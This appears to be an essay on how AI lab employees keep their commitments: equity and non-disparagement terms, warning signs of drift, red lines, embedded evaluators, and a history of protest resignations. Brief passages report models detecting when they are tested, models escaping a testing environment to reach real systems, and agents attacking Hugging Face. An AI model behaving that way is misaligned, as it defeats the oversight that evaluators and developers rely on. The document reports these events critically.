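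Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it got close to building AI as capable as people. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, even though refusing meant giving up his vested equity. The equity was worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. An ordinary confidentiality agreement still prevented him from disclosing everything he knew, but he could say that he had given up the equity to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, which someone who had signed could not have done.

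Vox published the terms on 17 May, the week Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. He said the provision should never have been in any document. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the statement, in which he called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai" and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

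Vox then obtained documents that made this harder to believe. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation papers containing the provision. According to Vox passages quoted by the blogger Hasnain, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault, but his signature was on a letter that told departing employees to sign within 60 days or lose their equity.

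Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew of the practice, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. But Todor Markov, an OpenAI employee at the time, said in a court declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and his part in the practice, Fortune (2025) reported. When Markov made the declaration, he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

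The threat could work even if OpenAI never took back any shares, because people who signed and kept quiet gave the company no reason to carry it out. The secrecy also meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was quiet because she was content or because she would lose her savings by talking. Someone deciding whether to sign couldn't easily ask how others had decided, because those who had signed weren't allowed to mention it.

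OpenAI reversed its policy within days of the second story. It promised not to cancel vested equity under any circumstances and released former employees from non-disparagement terms, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Some observers doubted that every former employee had been told, since anyone still bound couldn't complain, but the reporter who broke the story said she was confident that the change was widespread. It should also have let Kokotajlo keep his equity, though he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign. In June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that their allegations were so thin because other agreements still prevented them from saying more.

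Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity and was removing them because they conflicted with its mission. He also said the company regretted not making clear in some agreements that people could say they had signed. A former employee who would keep her shares whether or not she signed had much less at stake than Kokotajlo, but signing would have restricted what she could say in the same way.

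### When shares make it easier to leave

Someone with $20 million in vested shares doesn't need her job, so she can resign without another one lined up and can afford a lawyer. Another $83,000 matters much less to her than to a colleague in his tenth month with student loans, so the same vesting schedule gives him a much stronger reason to wait. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that other researchers, particularly at Google, have resigned over safety after years of work, presumably after their shares had vested. Anthropic's staff can now sell some of their shares, so more employees may be financially secure enough to disagree.

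A few people have left AI companies before much of their equity vested. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his first shares would have vested, though he still had equity in his previous employer, OpenAI. Ivan Vendrov left after about seven months, so he would have forfeited all his equity if it had a 12-month cliff. These cases show that some people leave despite having unvested equity, but they don't show how many stay because of it, since an employee who waits for her next vesting date has no reason to announce it.

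In January 2026 all seven Anthropic founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Dario Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", according to Fortune (2026). Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion at the time. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the pledge was worth $112 billion by the time the company listed. If the founders keep it, they will have $28 billion left, an average of $4 billion each, which is more than Forbes estimated they had before the pledge.

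Other employees have also pledged shares, which the company matches three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The article cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company could add $53 billion. Employees also hold special shares that carry votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

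An employee who has pledged to donate her shares is less likely to defend the company for personal gain, but she still has a reason to care about the share price. If she has promised the shares to a malaria charity with a three-to-one match, each extra dollar they are worth brings the charity four dollars. She may feel that she owes it to the children who would receive bed nets not to bring the price down. This would be a strong example of Albert Bandura's first kind of excuse, a worthy purpose. She would be freer to criticise the company if she had already sold the shares and donated the cash, but many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

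## How can a person notice in time?

Ruth's friends, influence and savings now all depend on her company, so she can't count on feeling uneasy when one of her commitments starts to weaken. She probably also overrates how readily she would object, as most people do. She would be safer watching for changes she could check against a diary or an old email, and deciding some of her responses in advance.

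### Seven warning signs

Each of these signs appears in a documented case:

- She still holds an objection but no longer raises it. Ivan Vendrov swallowed his doubts at Anthropic because he couldn't win the arguments.
- She describes a limit differently once she reaches it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on insiders in the same month that it had to start meeting it.
- Her reasons change while her conclusion stays the same. The shuttle's engineers explained each case of O-ring damage and kept clearing it to fly. Brockner (1992), in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, reviews evidence that people persist partly because they don't want to admit that their earlier investment was in vain. If Ruth is staying for that reason, refuting one of her arguments will only send her to look for another.
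- The date on which she plans to leave keeps moving. James Thomson stayed in government because he kept expecting peace talks on Vietnam within six months.
- She now wants proof that a release is dangerous, where she used to want proof that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers met this reversal the night before the Challenger launch.
- There is something she would rather not find out. One example is the trader who stopped himself from wondering about Bernard Madoff's fund.
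- Nobody asks the questions she joined the company to work on. Zoë Hitzig called her discovery of this at OpenAI a "slow realization", as Global News reports.

Any of these signs can be innocent. Ruth may have dropped an objection because someone answered it, or put off leaving because her mother fell ill. It can also be reasonable to want less proof of safety for the fifth model in a series than for the first. A single sign is reason for her to reread her old notes, but not enough to conclude that she has drifted.

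### Why four changes of mind tell her more than one

Ruth revises her view of outside testing, and the new view suits the company. Before she considers which way she moved, she thinks pressure and honest evidence are equally likely to have changed her mind. This example assumes that pressure moves a view the employer's way 90% of the time and that honest evidence does so 50% of the time. These percentages keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody seems to have measured either.

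In a hypothetical case, 100 researchers respond to pressure and 100 respond to evidence. After one revision, 90 of the first group and 50 of the second have moved towards their employer's view. If Ruth is one of these 140 people, the chance that pressure moved her is 90 in 140, or 64%. That is only a little higher than the 50% she started with, so one convenient change of mind is weak evidence that she responds to pressure.

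After four independent revisions, about 66 of the researchers under pressure have moved their employer's way every time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656), compared with about 6 of those who follow the evidence. The chance that pressure is responsible is now 91%. Ruth may have a decent argument for each of her four revisions and still have good reason to distrust the series. She would miss this if she examined only the latest revision.

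The answer depends on the assumptions. If the company's models really are safer than she expected, honest evidence might favour the company 70% of the time, and four shifts towards it would then make pressure 73% likely. If she had begun by thinking there was only a 10% chance of pressure, four shifts would raise it to 54%. Starting from even odds, three shifts towards the company and one away would also give only 54%. The calculation also assumes that the four shifts are independent. If the same six clean test results caused all of them, they count as roughly one shift, and the probability of pressure falls to about 64%.

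An employee should keep a dated list of every change of mind on matters her employer cares about, including the inconvenient ones. If she reconstructs the list from memory, she will probably forget some, and she can't know which.

### Precautions, and the evidence for them

An if-then plan names a situation and a response, such as "If someone proposes a release before the outside testers have reported, I will ask to postpone the vote." Psychologists call this an implementation intention. *Implementation Intentions*, an overview of the research, cites an estimate that people act on their good intentions only 53% of the time. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 independent tests of if-then plans and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations, which means that a typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without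 one.

Later work suggests that the benefit varies with the kind of outcome. According to Silicon Canals, a 2024 review of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.66. At the bottom of that range, a typical person who plans does better than only about 61% of those who don't.

People in such tests are usually trying to do something like exercise more, and no manager wants them to fail. Ruth has to carry out her plan in a meeting where everyone would prefer her to keep quiet. But if-then plans suit her problem in one respect, because a plan tied to a calendar event still works when a deadline has distracted her from the moral question. "If safety is at risk, I will speak up" is a poor plan because she would first have to notice that safety was at risk.

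A person can also set a limit in advance. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to get people to stop putting money into losing projects. One of the three that worked best was setting a minimum target that, if missed, would lead to a change of policy. The others were making a bad outcome less threatening and judging people on how they made a decision rather than how it turned out.

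Limits that people set for themselves don't always work, though. Setting their own stopping rule did little to help managers decide whether to withdraw a failing new product, probably because accurate rules are hard to write for complicated situations. The managers also read new information as more favourable than it was. A stopping rule from an informed outside source reduced that distortion. So Ruth should show her limit to someone who understands model testing and has no stake in the company, and ask whether it is in the right place.

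A review on a fixed date gives Ruth an occasion to compare her present views with what she wrote earlier. It will probably work better if somebody else takes part. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested, in a working organisation, whether it helps to separate responsibility for a first decision from responsibility for later ones, and found conditional support for the idea. Ruth's own committee wouldn't be a good substitute for an outsider, because groups can escalate a bad commitment more often and further than individuals.

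An outside confidant can remember what Ruth said last year and doesn't depend on her company for money or friends. No experiment seems to have tested whether this helps employees keep their commitments, so the case for it is mostly common sense. Confiding in an outsider also carries a risk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company suspected them of leaking secrets about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Its security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him.

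OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Balesni says the company had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a safety proposal. Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties.

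Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but Ruth can learn from the case either way. She can choose a confidant who doesn't work on AI, and talk about her own promises without mentioning the company's models. For example, she can say "I told you in March that I would object to something, and I haven't" without revealing any secrets. If the details matter, she should take them to a lawyer.

Savings matter because Ruth won't keep to a limit if she can't afford to. They also make a bad outcome less threatening, which Simonson and Staw found helped people abandon a project, though they didn't test it on people giving up a salary. If Ruth spends $8,000 a month and expects to need nine months to find other work, she needs $72,000 in cash. Company shares she can't yet sell don't count towards it.

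She may worry that all this preparation will make her leave too early. Some evidence suggests that undecided people more often make the opposite mistake. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) describes an experiment in which people struggling with a decision tossed a coin. 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment* explains that the economist Steven Levitt first offered them advice on making hard choices. Those who remained undecided made 22,500 tosses, and he asked them two and six months later what they had done and how happy they were.

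For important decisions, such as whether to quit a job, people assigned by the coin toss to make a change were more likely to make it. They were also happier six months later than people assigned to carry on as before. Only chance separated the two groups, so they should have been about equally happy if undecided people judged their situations well. In an earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016) concluded that people may be "excessively cautious" about life-changing choices.

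The participants were volunteers who couldn't decide, so the result doesn't apply to someone with a clear reason to stay. They also reported their own happiness, which doesn't show whether they did the right thing. Ruth could be happier after leaving even if she would have done more good by staying. But if she has gone back and forth for a year, she shouldn't treat staying as the safe choice just because it requires no decision.

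### A bad red line and a better one

A red line is an event or act that someone fixes in advance as the point at which she will object, refuse or leave. Here is a bad one that Ruth might write in January:

> I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously.

She means it, but it doesn't say what she would see if the company had stopped. A better version might read:

> If the company plans to release a model more capable than any it has released before, and outside testers will have had it for fewer than 15 working days, I will object in writing within two days and vote against the release. If the release goes ahead anyway, I will resign within a month. The only exception is if the testers state in writing that they had enough time. "More capable" means a higher score on the three tests listed below, however the company's policy defines it. I can change this only in January or July,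 after explaining my reasons to Hannah.

Hannah, a friend who works in a hospital, has a copy. Ruth put only her own intentions in it and checked with a lawyer that she may share it.

In March the company cuts outside testing from 25 working days to 20. In May it rewords its threshold so that only "substantially" more capable models need outside testing. The next model is somewhat more capable than the last, so it no longer needs outside testing, but the company keeps the test it has already booked. In June it brings the release forward by ten working days, which leaves the testers with ten.

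| | With the bad red line | With the better one |
|---|---|---|
| March: less time for testing | Twenty days still looks serious, so Ruth does nothing. | Twenty is more than 15, so she notes the cut and does nothing else. |
| May: new threshold | The company still has a threshold, and the new wording may be clearer. She does nothing. | Her own definition still covers the model, so the new wording makes no difference. |
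| June: earlier release | The policy no longer requires any outside testing, so ten days looks generous. | Ten is fewer than 15. She objects in writing and votes against the release. |

With the first red line, Ruth compares each event with the one before it, and by June she is grateful for a test that the company would have had to run in January. With the second, she compares the June plan with what she thought in January. The second line is better, but it isn't simply stricter, since she still doesn't object to what the company does in March or May.

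If the company gives the testers another week, Ruth stays, because the line has served its purpose. If the testers write that new software let them finish in ten days, her exception applies, because she would have accepted that reason beforehand and someone else has confirmed it. She can't count a reason that occurs to her in June, such as how badly the sales team needs the release, because she could have listed it in January and chose not to.

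The figure of 15 is partly arbitrary, and 14 days would not be a disaster. But without a number, Ruth would have to argue over each day with people who are good at arguing. A bigger weakness is that the line covers only the problems she foresaw. The company could give testers 15 days with a faulty version of the model, and Ruth might feel entitled to ignore it because nobody had crossed her line. She still needs the January and July reviews to catch what the line leaves out.

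### Checks that leaders can't quietly undo

A chief executive who writes a careful red line for her company can often rewrite it later without anyone being able to stop her. She may also prefer a vague one. Amodei, for example, said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but he gave no test for deciding that. Leaders who want to keep a commitment therefore need checks that somebody else controls, or at least checks they can't remove without the public noticing.

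A public record takes the least effort of these. Anthropic keeps an online archive of the safety goals it has completed or meaningfully changed, with the original wording and target dates. A reader can compare a goal from February with the version in October and ask what happened. Because the company maintains the archive, the record depends on the company's honesty, but deleting an old goal would be riskier than never having published it.

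Since autumn 2026 companies have also begun to admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work within an AI company for months and see some of what its own researchers see. Previously, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing can't catch the worst problems, because a model may do harm while the company is still using it internally, much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise that someone is testing it. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face did arise long before any release.

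Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives outsiders more access than most such arrangements. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing the redacted material.

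Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which reviews the risk of biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

A METR review that began before the embedded programme shows how such a check can work. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

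METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It said it based this conclusion on what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The company had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold, so METR's review may not have prompted the announcement. In an earlier filing, Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't always recognised a significant acceleration straight away and might miss one again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

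Anthropic may have chosen its wording out of caution, declaring the threshold met before it had to. Or it may have found a way to accept the threshold without admitting that it had already crossed it, which would resemble the second warning sign. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

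METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. But without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's own view of when it crossed the line.

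OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the company must be brought in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

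Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

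Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues it falls short of what Altman promised. He also noticed that OpenAI didn't mention the September promise. Instead, the company linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The programme may well satisfy the Accord, but anyone who judges it only against that will overlook the gap between "employee-like access" and a list of approved contacts.

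Embedded evaluators may drift too. They share offices with the people they assess, and they need the company's cooperation to do their work. The experiment with mock auditors suggests that barring them from owning shares removes only one source of bias. The companies also choose their evaluators and can presumably decline to renew the arrangement. Amodei proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would take that decision away from companies, including his own. Until then, a leader can end the arrangement, but she would have to explain why to journalists and probably to her own staff.

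### How these precautions go wrong

Even a specific red line can be read in more than one way. Suppose the company gives its new model to 50 customers after eight days of testing and calls this a "preview". Ruth could decide that a preview isn't a release, but she is poorly placed to judge, because she would have to resign if it were one. If she and Hannah agreed in January that Hannah would settle any dispute about the wording, the decision goes to someone who loses nothing either way. Hannah may misunderstand the technology, so Ruth should explain it to her, but she shouldn't say which reading she hopes for before Hannah decides.

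False alarms are also common. On the assumptions in the probability example, about 6 in 100 people who only follow the evidence will move their employer's way four times running. A company with 1,000 such employees would have about 60 whose records look alarming even though they did nothing wrong. People who notice the signs should therefore start with something easy, such as spending an evening going over their old notes with a candid friend. Resigning has serious consequences and is hard to reverse, so it should depend on a red line or on a considered judgement about the work.

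A conscientious person can take this too far. She might keep thirty red lines, search every compromise for hidden motives, and object to a missed deadline as fiercely as to a dangerous release. Her colleagues will stop listening, and she will fall into the self-indulgence that Bernard Williams warned about. She may resign over something trivial because leaving would end the anxiety, and tell herself she did it on principle. Two or three red lines and two reviews a year are probably enough. Between reviews she should get on with her work, unless somebody crosses one of the lines.

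## Who has left or spoken out, and why?

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, helped to design the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, the American-British programme to make it, only because he feared that Germany would make one first. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked for permission to return to Britain. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds at that point.

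### Why Rotblat's colleagues stayed

Rotblat first explained his decision publicly some 40 years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). America's nuclear science museum publishes a long extract as *Rotblat Account*. His doubts grew in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally, with thousands of Russians dying every day in the war against Germany, but he stayed for another nine months.

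Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because they feared a German atomic bomb, and he wondered why they didn't leave too. The most common reason they gave him was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the first test. Others meant to wait until the war with Japan was over, because the bomb might save American lives. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

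The first test took place in July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. Anyone who had put off the debate until after the test had only those three weeks to influence the decision, and waiting for peace meant missing the chance entirely. Rotblat's departure was unusual, but other scientists shared his concern about the bomb, and some objected without leaving. That July, the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to the president.

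When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, produced a thick file claiming that Rotblat was a Soviet spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The file included dates and conversations that Rotblat could easily disprove, and the intelligence chief admitted that it was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A colleague who privately shared his view would not have known that he held it.

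Rotblat moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons and received half of the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. His essay relies on old memories, and his colleagues might have described their motives more kindly. But he didn't present himself as a hero, and wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### Most people who resign do so quietly

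Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied how senior American officials resigned during the twentieth century. In their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*, they counted a resignation as a protest only if the official criticised the government publicly and under their own name, between six months before leaving and two years after. By this standard, 8.7% of the Americans who resigned did so in protest, compared with 53.8% of those in Britain, according to Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*.

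American officials had a practical reason to resign quietly. Only 3% of those who protested ever regained a job as senior as the one they had left, compared with 20% of those who left quietly. In Britain the protesters did slightly better, at 45.2% compared with 41.7%. Weisband and Franck thought this was because a British minister who resigns keeps his seat in Parliament, which gives him a platform and his own supporters. An AI researcher today is in some ways closer to the British minister, since a rival company will often hire her and a single online post can reach millions of people.

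The American percentages would fit a group of only 34 protesters, one of whom regained a senior post, so they could have been very different if a few careers had gone another way. Shapiro objects that the figures can't show why anyone left or why they didn't return. A protester may have lost his chance because the other party won the next election, or may have had enough of government. Shapiro also doesn't accept that protesters are the more principled group. Harold Ickes resigned loudly from President Truman's cabinet, and Truman thought Ickes simply wanted to be president. Dean Acheson left the Roosevelt administration quietly in 1933 because he believed that voters had chosen the president, not him, to decide economic policy.

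Protest resignations have also become more common since then. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) counts more than 100 federal officials who resigned on principle during the first Trump administration. According to Common Dreams, the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington has documented dozens of public protests during the second, a level it called "without known precedent". Neither count is given as a share of all resignations, so they can't be compared with the 8.7%.

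Rotblat would count as a quiet leaver under Weisband and Franck's definition, because he kept his reasons to himself for 40 years. So would Ivan Vendrov, who resigned from Anthropic in April 2023 and described his doubts in 2026.

### OpenAI and Google, 2020 to 2024

One of the first and most consequential departures from an AI lab was Dario Amodei's. He ran research at OpenAI until he left at the end of 2020, and he and several colleagues founded Anthropic the next year. They were worried about OpenAI's approach to safety and argued that theirs would be more responsible, according to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*. Little is publicly known about how hard they tried to change OpenAI before leaving. Amodei said in a 2024 interview that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people with a different vision should go and pursue it. OpenAI thanked him publicly and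 said that the new project would probably focus more on research and less on products.

Anthropic's founders gave up their jobs at OpenAI but gained a company of their own, so their exit was very different from Rotblat's. Their departure may have made the industry more careful, but it also gave OpenAI another strong commercial competitor.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He had once thought machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. His departure is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to speak freely as an employee than of wrongdoing at Google.

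When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2025) says he had already been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders, and his grievances included his team's unsuccessful requests for computing power. Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’* reports that he called leaving "one of the hardest things I have ever done" because he thought the problem he was working on was urgent. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

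Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, resigned in the same week but wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial advanced AI. An outsider would have expected him to be at least as critical as Leike, because their team had been neglected and he had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier. He may have been more hopeful, or he may have preferred to keep his criticism private.

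Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by that August. One was John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, who also moved to Anthropic. He said that OpenAI had supported work on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, but that he wanted to concentrate on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, had resigned in April. The following January, another former OpenAI safety researcher, Steven Adler, announced that he had left and called the race to build human-level AI a very risky gamble. These people all left within a year, but Schulman's statement shows that not all of them left in protest.

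### Three resignations in early 2026

In his resignation letter to colleagues at Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma described the pressure to set one's values aside and warned that "the world is in peril". But he didn't say exactly why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out, so the letter is difficult to use as evidence against the company. He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026).

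Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI that week, had a much more specific objection, to the advertisements the company had just started to put in ChatGPT. She compared OpenAI's course to Facebook's. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she called the result an unprecedented "archive of human candor". OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and not to let them influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig worried that it wouldn't keep these promises once its income depended on advertising. Her forecast could be wrong, but anyone can check it in a few years by comparing how OpenAI handles advertising with what it promised in 2026.

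Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran robotics and consumer hardware at OpenAI, resigned publicly in March 2026 after the company made a deal with the Pentagon. The deal followed Anthropic's refusal to let the armed forces use its models without limits. Gizmodo reports that Kalinowski wrote that she had "deep respect for Sam and the team" and was proud of their work. Sam Altman had acknowledged that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He was criticizing how the deal looked and how quickly OpenAI made it, which doesn't show that he thought it was wrong.

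### Jacob Coxon's charge against both companies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced in posts on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had moved earlier in 2026 because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report that draws on his interview with The Wall Street Journal.

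"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". He thought a company should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way before it tries to solve alignment in a hurry. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the posts at length.

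Despite the harsh wording, Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules. He told Mills, a reporter at Axios, that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen next, since "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also considered Anthropic's efforts sincere, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, but thought no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments intervened or all the companies slowed down together. When he wrote that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, he seems to have meant that taking part in the race at all was irresponsible, however carefully the company behaved.

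His statement that he hadn't seen Anthropic cut corners is some evidence in its favour, because he had every opportunity to say the opposite. It isn't strong evidence, because he was fairly junior, had been there for four months, and worked on training models rather than checking them. ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that over the summer Anthropic also announced that its models had broken out of a testing environment and gained access to real computer systems, about a week after OpenAI announced the same. An accident like that can happen without a company deliberately cutting corners.

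Coxon joined Anthropic in about May, three months after it dropped its promise to pause, and he must have known that it was competing with OpenAI. So something else probably changed his mind. He told Mills that his breaking point was the combination of competitive pressure and models that had become harder to monitor. He said it was now "just a daily fact" of working with the models that they could detect when someone was testing them. He also thought that the recent security incidents had made the danger evident. Some of these reasons were new since he had joined, but he could have given others before he accepted the job.

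He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he gave them all up. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Critics often suspect that warnings about all-powerful AI are advertising, but giving up his shares makes that less plausible in his case. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could gain a little if his posts drove customers or staff from Anthropic to OpenAI. But he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly, so that motive seems unlikely.

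In his posts, he doesn't mention raising any objection inside either company. He may have done so privately, or he may have thought a junior researcher had no chance of talking two companies out of a race. His one visible attempt at a remedy was to move to the employer he considered safer, and when that didn't satisfy him, he left the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

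He believed that incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

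### The colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Resignations like Coxon's had happened before, mostly at OpenAI. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) observed that his was unusual because two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly confirmed part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. (CNN's report, which KSL carried, mistakenly says under 10%.) He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

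Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

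Hubinger and Marks confirmed only part of what Coxon had written. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", about four years away, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about future systems that improve themselves. He didn't say that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Marks's remark about senior staff is an insider's impression, and nobody seems to have published a survey that would test it.

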